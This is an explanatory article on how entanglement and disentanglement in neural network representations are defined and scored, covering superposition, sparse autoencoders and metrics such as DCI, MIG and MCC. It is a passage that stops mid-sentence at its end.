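# Disentanglement in neural network representations: how it is measured, and what sparsity and bottlenecks do to it

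## What does it mean for a representation to be entangled?

A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for an input such as an image or a sentence. Researchers call a representation entangled when it mixes properties of the input that it could have kept apart, and disentangled when it keeps them apart. For example, the colour and size of a ball in a picture can vary independently. A representation of the ball is disentangled if it stores the colour in one number and the size in another, and entangled if it stores two numbers that each depend on both.

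A disentangled network is easier to understand because each part of it represents one thing. It is also safer to edit, since adjusting the part for colour is less likely to change the size by accident. Many researchers also expect such networks to generalise better. For example, a network that has learned colour and size separately should be able to handle a large red ball even if every red ball in its training data was small. Better generalisation is a prediction about disentangled representations, not part of their definition.

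Papers use "entangled" in at least four senses, and a network can be entangled in one sense but fully disentangled in another.

### Layers, features and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units, also called neurons. A unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit's output is called its activation. A layer with d units therefore turns every input into a point in a d-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A regulariser is an extra term, such as a penalty on large weights, added to the loss to favour some solutions over others.

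Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Moving along the direction strengthens the property, and projecting the activations onto it measures how strongly the property is present. A single unit is the special case of a direction along one axis. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the joint picture were close to the sum of the activations for the other two, while the raw pixels did not add up in this way. The test covered only about ten sets of pictures, but many other results support the same view. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey them in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that the linear view is a useful approximation that fails in some cases, because networks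 also store some concepts along curves or in other shapes that no single direction captures.

Researchers often test whether a layer contains information about a property by training a linear probe, a small model that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but as Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the network uses it.

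An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. Its encoder computes the code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations h of a layer in another network, computes a code z that is several times longer than h, and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by one entry of z. Its usual loss is ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the decoder. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers usually fix the length of the learned directions, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making z any sparser. They hope that each entry of z will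 stand for one intelligible feature, even where the units of the original layer do not.

### Two factors and two units

Suppose a layer has two units and the data have two factors of variation, colour c (from 0 for blue to 1 for red) and size s (from 0 for small to 1 for large). In the aligned code, the first unit's activation is c and the second's is s. The rotated code turns the same points by 45 degrees, so the activations are (c − s)/√2 and (c + s)/√2.

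| Object | Aligned code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| small blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| small red | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| large blue | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| large red | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

If a small blue ball turns red, one unit changes in the aligned code and both units change in the rotated code. The rotation loses no information, because colour and size can be recovered from the rotated activations h₁ and h₂ as c = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and s = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. A linear probe can learn these weighted sums, so it can decode colour and size equally well from either code.

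Changing the coordinates of a representation may also leave the network's output unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. If we multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now means something else.

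The choice of axes matters when a network applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. The large blue ball is (0, 1) in the aligned code, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the rotated code it is (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71), and the formulas above then give a colour of 0.5 and a size of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture singles out its axes like this. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the hidden units that pass through such a function have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, does not have one, so the difference between the aligned and the rotated code there is largely a matter of description.

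### Factors mixed across units

Most inputs are entangled before a network processes them. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) uses the example of face photographs, in which identity and expression both affect the pixels. Identity is irrelevant to classifying expressions, but it may well account for most of the difference between two pictures.

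One remedy is to learn features that ignore identity. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013), in *Representation Learning*, call this invariance and distinguish it from disentangling. An invariant feature discards information, which is fine if the designer knows in advance what the task needs. Often the designer does not know, or wants one set of features to serve several tasks with different needs. They therefore advise separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They describe factors as things that tend to change independently of one another, with only a few changing at a time in a sequence of real observations. They offered no formula and said that nobody knew how to turn the goal into a training criterion.

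Many later researchers took the goal to be one factor per unit, a definition under which the aligned code is disentangled but the rotated code is not.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a definition that gives a different verdict. They start from the transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the others alone, such as moving an object or recolouring it. In mathematical terms these transformations form a group G, and in simple worlds G splits into a product of subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ, one for each aspect. Let f be the map from states of the world to representations. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it meets two conditions:

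- Each transformation of the world has a counterpart among the representations, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state w and transformation g. It makes no difference whether one recolours the ball and then computes its representation, or computes the representation first and applies the counterpart of recolouring to it.
- The space of representations divides into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the transformations in Gᵢ affect Zᵢ and no other subspace.

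Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of subspaces rather than units, and they say explicitly that the subspaces need not line up with the axes. In the rotated code, changing the colour moves the activations along one diagonal, and changing the size moves them along the other. Each diagonal is a subspace that only one factor affects, so the rotated code counts as disentangled. A subspace may also have several dimensions. In their example, an object moves around a grid whose edges wrap round, and its colour steps around a circle of hues. The three factors are horizontal position, vertical position and colour. A natural code gives each factor its own circle, which takes two numbers to represent, so the three factors occupy six units.

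The definition still excludes some representations, such as one whose first unit carries colour and whose second carries colour multiplied by size. The effect of a change in size then depends on the colour, whichever directions are chosen. 3D rotation does not split into three independent parts, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing the two in the opposite order. A representation therefore has to keep rotation as a single factor.

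The definition's weakness is that it depends on how the group is split but gives no way to choose the right split. One group can split in several ways, including some that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and watching what stays the same. That may be so, but the definition still leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the right split.

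### Independent units are something else

Several well-known training methods roughly require only that the units be statistically independent, without reference to factors. Independence means that the value of one unit carries no information about the value of another. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) argues that these methods conflate two different goals, and the two-unit example supports this argument.

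The covariance of the two units in the rotated code is (Var c − Var s)/2. If colour and size have equal variance, this is zero, so the units are uncorrelated even though each mixes both factors. If colour and size are also independent and normally distributed, the rotated units are independent too, and a test of independence cannot distinguish the two codes. With other distributions it sometimes can. For example, if c and s are independent and, measured from their averages, spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first rotated unit reaches its maximum only when c is 1 and s is −1, so the second unit must then be zero. The rotated units are therefore dependent, although uncorrelated, and only the aligned code passes the test.

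The problem is worse when the factors are correlated, as real ones usually are. The covariance formula for the rotated code does not contain the correlation between c and s. So if large balls tend to be red, only the aligned code's units are correlated, and a preference for independence favors the entangled code. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble et al., 2020) proves a general result of this kind for generative models, which learn to produce data from a few hidden variables. In the paper's example, the factors are foot size and body height. A model that gives each factor its own hidden variable and treats those variables as independent will also generate very short people with very large feet, so it can fit the data better by using other variables.

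*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoding can put correlated factors into independent subspaces, even when the training data are labeled with the true value of every factor. The paper proposes conditional independence instead. Roughly, this means that among people of the same height, the part of the encoding for height should give no information about the part for foot size.

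### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers who study large language models have no list of true factors, so they look at what makes individual neurons fire. They often find that a neuron responds to several unrelated features, and they call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, which is that changing the neuron's activation must also alter the network's behaviour in connection with more than one of those features.

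Superposition, a leading explanation for entanglement, occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap.

Two units can store three features, "red", "large" and "round", as three directions 120 degrees apart. For an object that is only red, the projection onto "red" is 1 and the projections onto "large" and "round" are both −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is perfect. For an object that is red and large, both features come out at half strength. For one that is red, large and round, the three directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for an object with none of these features. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial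 data and showed that superposition arises when the features are sparse enough.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, which is a property of a whole layer rather than of a single neuron. Both neurons in the rotated code respond to colour and to size, but there are only two factors for the two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, describe this situation: the features do not interfere with one another, but the neurons remain polysemantic because the features do not run along the axes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) adds that neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights, which has not learned to pack features together. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language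 models as a well-supported hypothesis.

The distinction matters for fixing entanglement because a suitable rotation turns the rotated code into the aligned one, but no rotation can fit three perpendicular directions into two dimensions.

### Overlapping classes

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use "entangled" to describe classes rather than factors. When a network sorts pictures into classes, each picture corresponds to a point in the space of a given layer's activations. The classes are entangled in that layer if a point's near neighbours often belong to other classes, and disentangled if nearly all of them belong to the point's own class.

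This measure depends only on the distances between points, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the aligned and rotated codes score the same whatever the classes are. An aligned code can also have entangled classes. If the balls are labelled by the shop that sold them, and every shop sells all colours and sizes, the classes overlap completely even in the aligned code.

Overlap of this kind is not obviously a fault. Frosst and colleagues found that, as a standard image classifier trained, the classes separated steadily in the output layer of the last block, while in the layers just below it the overlap fell at first and then grew. They then added a regulariser that rewards overlap in the hidden layers. Average test accuracy rose from 90.25 to 91.06 percent on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and from 89.71 to 89.90 percent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). These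 are small gains over deliberately plain baselines, and the Fashion-MNIST figures average only four runs. Still, accuracy rose, whereas the word "entangled" would suggest a fall. Frosst and colleagues suggest that hidden layers do better when they group pictures by similarities that cut across the classes.

### Fractured computation

All the senses so far concern a layer's activations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is about how a network computes them. It describes a fractured entangled representation (FER). A representation is fractured if the network splits a single concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts, as it would if it counted bricks by one mechanism and apples by another. It is entangled if mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with each other. In an image generator,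 for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. In the opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), the network computes each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps it separate from unrelated concepts. The paper compares FER to a program full of copied and pasted code, and UFR to one that defines each function once.

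A layer can pass every test of one factor per unit even when the computation that produced it is fractured. Suppose a network estimates the size of red balls through one chain of units and the size of blue balls through another, then adds the two results in a single unit. That unit carries only size. If a second unit carries only colour, the layer has the aligned code and passes the tests. But the network has learned to estimate size twice, so further training on red balls could improve its estimates for red balls and do nothing for blue ones. The reverse is also possible, since a network could compute size once and colour once, then store the results in the rotated code.

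The difference also cannot be seen in a network's inputs and outputs. This is the main claim of Kumar and colleagues, who compare pairs of networks that draw nearly the same picture in very different ways internally. They also consider the objection that the messier networks only look messy because of the choice of axes. They examine the activations along other axes and change the weights in random directions, and still find the disorder.

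FER is the least precisely defined of these ideas. Higgins and colleagues give a formal definition, superposition can be identified by comparing two numbers, and the overlap of classes has a formula, but FER has only descriptions and a handful of well-studied examples. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original paper, write that a mechanistic understanding of FER and UFR is still undeveloped. They rely on small networks in which a person can inspect every unit as a picture.

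## How is entanglement scored when the true factors are known?

Some datasets list the true value of every factor for every input, usually because a program drew the pictures. In Shapes3D, for example, each picture shows one object in a coloured room, and the dataset records the object's shape, size and colour. Researchers can then compare a network's units with the factors and express the match as a number, usually between 0 and 1. They have invented many such scores, which often give conflicting results for the same network.

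One reason is that there are several properties to measure. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call a representation modular if each unit carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor takes up only one or a few units, and explicit if a simple model such as a linear probe can recover the factors. The aligned code has all three properties, while the rotated code is explicit but neither modular nor compact.

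### DCI

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) in 2018. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation for L units and K factors:

1. Train a probe to predict each factor from all the units.
2. Measure how much the probe relies on each unit for each factor. In a linear probe this importance is the absolute value of the unit's weight, and in a probe built from decision trees it depends on how useful the splits on that unit are. Scale the importances so that they add up to 1 for each factor.
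3. For disentanglement, turn each unit's importances into shares p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1. The unit's score is 1 + Σ p_k log_K p_k, which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. Average over the units, weighting each by its total importance.
4. For completeness, do the same for each factor across the units, with logarithms to base L, and take the plain average over factors.
5. For informativeness, subtract the probe's average prediction error from 1.

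Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 if one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and it is 1 if all shares are equal.

With two factors, the logarithms are to base 2. If the two units have the shares (1, 0) and (0, 1), both entropies are 0 and disentanglement is 1. If both have (0.5, 0.5), both entropies are 1 and disentanglement is 0. The rotated code is a case of this, because the formulas that recover colour and size from it give both units equal weight. Now suppose the shares are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8):

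- The first unit's entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so its score is 0.531.
- The second unit's entropy is 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.722, so its score is 0.278.

If the units have equal weight, disentanglement is about 0.40, even though at least 80 percent of each unit's importance is for one factor. Entropy rises steeply as soon as a share moves away from 0, so a fairly well separated code can get a middling score.

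A disentanglement score of 1 means that each unit the probe uses helps predict only one factor. A completeness score of 1 means that the probe predicts each factor from a single unit, and an informativeness score of 1 means that it makes no errors. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if a linear probe scores 1 on all three, and there are as many units as factors, then the units match the factors except in order, sign and scale. With a nonlinear probe, each unit may also be a reversibly distorted version of its factor. The nonlinear result requires an importance measure that is zero only when the probe does not use the unit, and some popular measures do not meet this requirement.

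DCI also heavily penalizes units that weakly reflect factors other than their main one. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) constructs a code in which each unit reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, and shows that its DCI score is only 0.6. Whether this is a defect in the metric depends on how much those weak dependencies matter for the intended use.

### Mutual information gap and modularity

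Two other scores replace the probe with mutual information. The mutual information I(z; v) between a unit z and a factor v measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about v. It is 0 if z and v are independent. If v has a finite set of values and z determines v, it equals the factor's entropy, H(v).

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, defined the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, take the unit with the most information about it and the unit with the second most, and compute

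(I(best unit; v) − I(second-best unit; v)) / H(v).

MIG is the gap averaged over factors. A score of 1 means that every factor has one unit that determines it and no other unit with any information about it. Chen and colleagues chose the gap because it penalises rotated codes, in which several units share a factor, and codes with duplicate units.

MIG does not check whether a unit also encodes other factors. If one unit determines every factor and the other units carry no information about them, every gap is 1. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem on simple data, where strong regularisation gathered all the factors in one unit and MIG went up. The paper excluded such models for this reason.

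Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is computed unit by unit instead. For a unit with mutual information m_f with each of N factors, let θ be the largest of these values. The unit's score is 1 − Σ m_f² / (θ²(N − 1)), where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest m_f. Modularity is the average over units, and it is 1 if each unit has information about exactly one factor. But a code in which every unit stores colour and none stores size also scores 1. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore pair modularity with an explicitness score, which measures how well a simple classifier can recover each factor from the whole code.

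### Mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) comes from research on independent component analysis, the problem of recovering separate sources from mixtures of them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka. The MCC is the average absolute correlation between paired units and factors, using the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. A score of 1 means each factor has its own unit, which equals the factor apart from scale, sign and an added constant.

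*ICE-BeeM* (2020) also applies MCC when the factors are unknown, by comparing the units of two networks trained from different random weights. A high value then means that training gives reproducible units, but it doesn't show that those units match the true factors.

Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. The appendix to *ICE-BeeM* illustrates MCC with units that are the squares of the factors and calls the match perfect, but a factor spread symmetrically around zero has a correlation of 0 with its own square. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) points out this problem and fits a small network to each matched pair on half of the data to remove the nonlinearity, then computes the correlation on the other half. Correlating ranks instead of values is simpler and works for any distortion that preserves or reverses order.

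MCC is the most common metric in research on identifiability. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² (the share of a factor's variance that a probe explains) and two on DCI. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (October 2026) still reports MCC, along with a variant that averages the MCC scores computed in each domain.

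### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC to measure modularity, explicitness and compactness in one framework. They divide the mutual information between each unit and each factor by the factor's entropy, drop units that hardly vary, and compute three scores:

- InfoM, for modularity. For each unit, divide its largest value by the sum of its values, and average over units. With n factors the result lies between 1/n and 1, so stretch it to run from 0 to 1.
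- InfoC, for compactness. Do the same for each factor across the units.
- InfoE, for explicitness. Measure how much a linear model's error in predicting each factor falls when it can see the units. For continuous factors this is R².

A score of 1 still means one factor per unit, one unit per factor, or perfect linear prediction, depending on the metric. Like modularity, InfoM does not detect factors that are missing from the representation, and only InfoE would.

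Intermediate values are not comparable between scores, even when the scores are meant to measure the same property. Suppose a unit has normalised mutual information 0.8 with colour and 0.2 with size, and the two factors have equal entropy. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula gives 1 − 0.04/0.64 = 0.94, while InfoM gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60. If the unit's importance to a probe were split between colour and size in the same proportions, DCI would give 0.28.

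### Why the scores disagree

The table below gives scores for four codes for the small blue, small red, large blue and large red balls, assuming all four balls are equally common. "Colour twice" has three units, which store c, c and s. "Packed" has two units. One stores c + 2s, whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 identify the four balls, and the other is empty.

| Code | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG | Modularity | MCC |
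|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Colour twice | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Packed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

These figures assume a linear probe that relies equally on the two copies of colour, and they count the empty unit's correlation as 0. The rotated code has an MCC of 0.71 because each unit still correlates with each factor at 1/√2, so a thoroughly mixed code can have a fairly high MCC.

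**One factor in several units.** MIG and completeness penalise a code that stores colour twice, whereas disentanglement, modularity and MCC do not. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should not be part of the definition. Their example is an object's orientation. If a single unit stores the angle, its value jumps from 360 degrees to 0 even though the two pictures are identical. Storing the sine and cosine in two units avoids the jump, but both units are needed to recover the angle, so the code scores lower on compactness. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues add in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) that something as complex as a facial expression is unlikely to fit into one number.

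This may explain some of the disagreements between metrics on trained networks. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained the same image model ten times on Shapes3D. On average it scored 0.83 on DCI disentanglement, 0.92 on the FactorVAE score and 0.22 on MIG. The FactorVAE score is computed by holding one factor fixed, finding the unit that varies least, and testing how reliably the fixed factor can be identified from that unit. We would expect this pattern of scores if most units encode one factor but most factors are encoded by several units.

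**Several factors in one unit.** The packed code gets the opposite scores, with the maximum for MIG and completeness and zero for disentanglement and modularity. Disentanglement and modularity are the better metrics for anyone who wants to edit the ball's colour without changing its size.

**Correlated factors.** Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose colour depends on its type. Even in a perfectly aligned code, the unit for type then carries information about colour, and scores based on mutual information count this as entanglement. In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) prove that no linear recoding of a representation avoids the conflict between tracking correlated factors and keeping units separate. Units can correlate less strongly with their own factors if they must be uncorrelated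 with one another, and less strongly still if each must be uncorrelated with every other factor. If colour and size have a correlation of 0.8 and the representation contains both exactly, their formulas give a maximum of 1 with neither constraint, 0.89 with the first and 0.6 with the second. A score that rewards either kind of separation therefore favours a code that tracks the factors less well.

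Hsu and colleagues note that a code with more active units than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, and they prioritize modularity. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders with 5 to 500 units on photographs of a robot arm with seven factors. As the number of units grew, informativeness rose from 0.75 to 1.00, and explicitness, which is higher when a probe needs less extra capacity to reach its lowest error, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. They recommend reporting the size of the representation alongside the scores, since a wide layer may look better only because a linear probe has more weights.

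Scores also depend on the probe or estimator used to compute them. For DCI, Eastwood and Williams used a sparse linear model or a random forest, while the large comparison in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used boosted decision trees with default settings, trained on 10,000 examples. Hsu and colleagues criticise DCI because its value depends heavily on settings such as the depth of the trees. Mutual information has a similar problem for continuous units, since the usual method sorts their values into bins and the result depends on the bins. InfoMEC instead estimates it from the distances between neighbouring data points. In variational autoencoders, whose encoders add noise to each unit, the score can also depend on whether the units are scored before or after the noise is added. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*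 (2026) computed MIG both ways and found lower values with the noise.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Hsu and colleagues scored the same networks with DCI and InfoMEC on four image datasets. Across networks, the rank correlation between the two frameworks was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. Their own autoencoder, which restricts each unit to ten learned values, scored 0.50 on InfoC, the InfoMEC measure of compactness. β-TCVAE, an autoencoder trained to make its units independent, scored 0.59. On DCI completeness, which is meant to measure the same property, their autoencoder scored higher, with 0.47 against 0.27 for β-TCVAE.

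### Testing the scores

Most comparisons of scores use trained networks, for which the correct score is unknown. Joshi and colleagues avoided this by constructing the units directly from the factors with formulas, so any wrong score was due to the scoring method and not to training. They tested each kind of relationship among the factors with each kind of encoder. The factors were independent, correlated, or linked by an exact rule, in which one factor depended on a single other factor or on several. In an electrical circuit, for example, resistance is a function of temperature, and voltage is the product of current and resistance. The encoders produced exact copies of the factors, distorted copies, linear mixtures, codes with factors missing, several kinds of code with surplus units, or pure noise. The standard setting had five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions.

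**Sample size.** MCC stabilized by about 100 samples in most settings. DCI disentanglement, R², MIG and InfoM needed about 500 or more, and MIG and InfoM gave no value with 50. R² with distorted copies was the least stable, with a standard deviation between repetitions of about 0.35 at 50 samples, compared with less than 0.01 for MCC. A stable score can still be wrong, as the results for correlated factors show.

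**Correlated factors.** When the units were linear mixtures, MCC rose with the correlation between the factors and reached 0.97, although the mixing had not changed. The paper explains this with a formula for two units that each contain their own factor plus ε times the other. The correlation between a unit and its own factor is (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ), where ρ is the correlation between the factors. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9. When the units were exact copies of at least five factors, MIG should have been 1, but it was about 0.8 for independent factors and about 0.2 for factors with a correlation of 0.99. DCI disentanglement separated copies from mixtures better, but with ten factors it fell almost to zero for even moderate mixing, so it could not distinguish a mixture from a useless code.

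**Predictability mistaken for disentanglement.** In another test, every unit was an exact copy of its factor, and only the rule linking two of the factors varied. DCI disentanglement and R² still changed with the rule, and fell when the dependent factor was harder to predict. For DCI, this is partly because more than one unit can predict the same factor. If one factor is the cube of another, decision trees can predict either factor from either unit, so they divide the importance between the two units and the score drops. A linear probe cannot use the cubic relationship and relies only on the matching unit, so the score stays at 1. Extra data did not remove the drop, which was largest when there were few factors. MCC stayed near 1 for these exact copies.

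**Missing factors.** MCC remained at 1 when the code kept only one factor out of ten, because it averages over matched pairs and ignores unmatched factors. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors lost. For DCI, Joshi and colleagues prove that disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the data grow, because a lost factor receives no importance and so has no weight. Yet disentanglement declined steadily in one of their experiments, probably because step 2 of the calculation scales each factor's importances to add up to 1, which inflates the random importances left by a failed probe. In either case, informativeness is the part of DCI that reveals the loss. R² and disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 when the missing factor was a function of one that remained, but no score accounted for redundancy when the missing factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends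 on current and resistance.

**Surplus units.** MCC and DCI disentanglement still distinguished separated codes from mixed ones when there were twice as many units as factors, but they became unreliable with more. DCI disentanglement for a linear mixture rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of units per factor went from 1.5 to 10. When each factor was spread over its own group of units, as with the sine and cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to 0.65 with ten, although all the factors remained recoverable.

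MCC can give pure noise a high score because it searches for the best matches, and some correlations are always high by chance. With half as many units as samples, it gave noise a score of 0.83, while R² stayed near 0. Joshi and colleagues warn against MCC whenever there is more than one unit per ten samples, but their own estimate of the noise score, roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m units and n samples, implies that the main problem is small samples. For 4,096 units, the estimate is 0.24 with 300 samples but only 0.05 with 8,192, even though there is still one unit for every two samples.

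The study does not cover discrete factors, such as shape, or encoders that add noise. Standard test sets such as Shapes3D have discrete factors, so the thresholds may not apply to them exactly. The constructed codes are also tidier than those a network learns.

### Which score fits which question

| Question | Suitable score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does each unit carry only one factor? | DCI disentanglement or InfoM | Add informativeness or InfoE, in case factors are missing |
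| Does each factor occupy only one unit? | MIG, DCI completeness or InfoC | Sensible codes for angles lose marks |
| Can a simple model recover the factors? | R² from a linear probe, or InfoE | The rotated code gets full marks |
| Is each unit a copy of one factor? | MCC | Needs uncorrelated factors, about as many units as factors, and ample samples |

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when the factors are correlated. R² is a good choice for testing whether the information is present, but it cannot show whether different units encode different factors. When a program generates the data, it is better to draw the factors independently for the test set, even if they were correlated in training.

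Sometimes the natural parts of a representation are blocks of units, as in the definition by Higgins and colleagues. One can then compute the same scores on blocks instead of units, but the comparison is fair only if the competing networks also have blocks. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored a model of actions in video on its four blocks and reported a modularity of 0.86, a MIG of 0.68 and a DCI of 0.88. The best competing model reached 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60, but the competing models had no blocks, so each was treated as a single block. Some of the difference may come from how the code was divided.

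Any score is easier to interpret alongside reference scores. Joshi and colleagues advise also computing it for random units, with the same numbers of units, factors and samples. On the same data, scoring an exact copy of the factors would give a ceiling, and scoring a rotated copy would show what a representation known to be entangled gets. If the rotated copy gets an MCC of 0.71, an MCC of 0.75 is weak evidence of disentanglement.

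## How is entanglement measured when the features are unknown?

DCI, MIG and MCC all compare units with a list of true factor values, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers cannot name every property of a sentence, such as its topic, tone and grammatical structure, let alone label them all for every word of the training text. A partial list can hide entanglement. For example, if a neuron responds to both French text and square brackets, but the list includes only the language of the text, DCI misses the brackets and the neuron looks perfectly disentangled. The properties that people can label also tend to be correlated in natural text, and nobody can regenerate that text with independent factors, as one can with the images in Shapes3D.

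Without a list of the network's real features, researchers use substitutes such as class labels, the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or a few facts that the model can recall. Some also examine neurons one at a time, or measure how far a neuron's outputs depart from a bell curve. Each substitute relies on an assumption. The most common and most doubtful assumption is that the SAE's entries are the network's real features.

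### Distances between classes

The soft nearest neighbour loss needs only class labels. Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2007, and Frosst and colleagues later turned it into a measure of overlap between classes. For a batch of b inputs with activations xᵢ and classes yᵢ, the loss is

−(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

The fraction is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour belongs to the point's own class, when nearer points are more likely to be picked. A higher loss means the classes are more entangled. For example, if T is 1 and a point has two neighbours, one of its own class at distance 1 and one of another class at distance 2, their weights are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e⁻⁴ = 0.02. The probability is then 0.95, and the point's term in the average is −log 0.95 = 0.05. If both neighbours were at distance 1, the probability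 would be 0.5 and the term would be 0.69. The temperature T controls how much distant points count. Frosst and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest loss, so they don't have to set it by hand.

The small gain in accuracy from rewarding overlap in the hidden layers has been attributed to regularisation. Consistent with this, a network trained this way on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, started to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one.

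They also measured the loss in a network trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. This adversarial training makes a network more robust. In a small network for handwritten digits, it raised the loss from 1.39 to 2.21 in the first convolutional layer and from 0.75 to 1.97 in the second, then lowered it from 1.75 to 0.46 in the fully connected layer that follows. The robust network therefore mixed the classes more in its early layers and separated them more sharply later on. The comparison covers one pair of networks, measured on 128 digits.

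Direct repeats of the accuracy experiment are hard to find. *σ²R Loss* (2020) points out that Frosst and colleagues did not compare their method with center loss, an established penalty on the spread within each class. Kornblith (2020), in *What's in a Loss Function for Image Classification?*, compared many training losses and output regularisers and found that they changed the hidden representations only in the last few layers. Any accuracy gains from those methods therefore probably don't come from changes in the early or middle layers. This does not contradict the result of Frosst and colleagues, whose bonus acts on the hidden layers directly, but their result has little support from other work. Others have used the formula only to measure entanglement. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022), for example, applies it layer by layer to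 see how far adversarial examples mix with ordinary test pictures.

### Counting effective features

One could measure superposition by counting a layer's features and comparing the total with its number of dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count them with an SAE:

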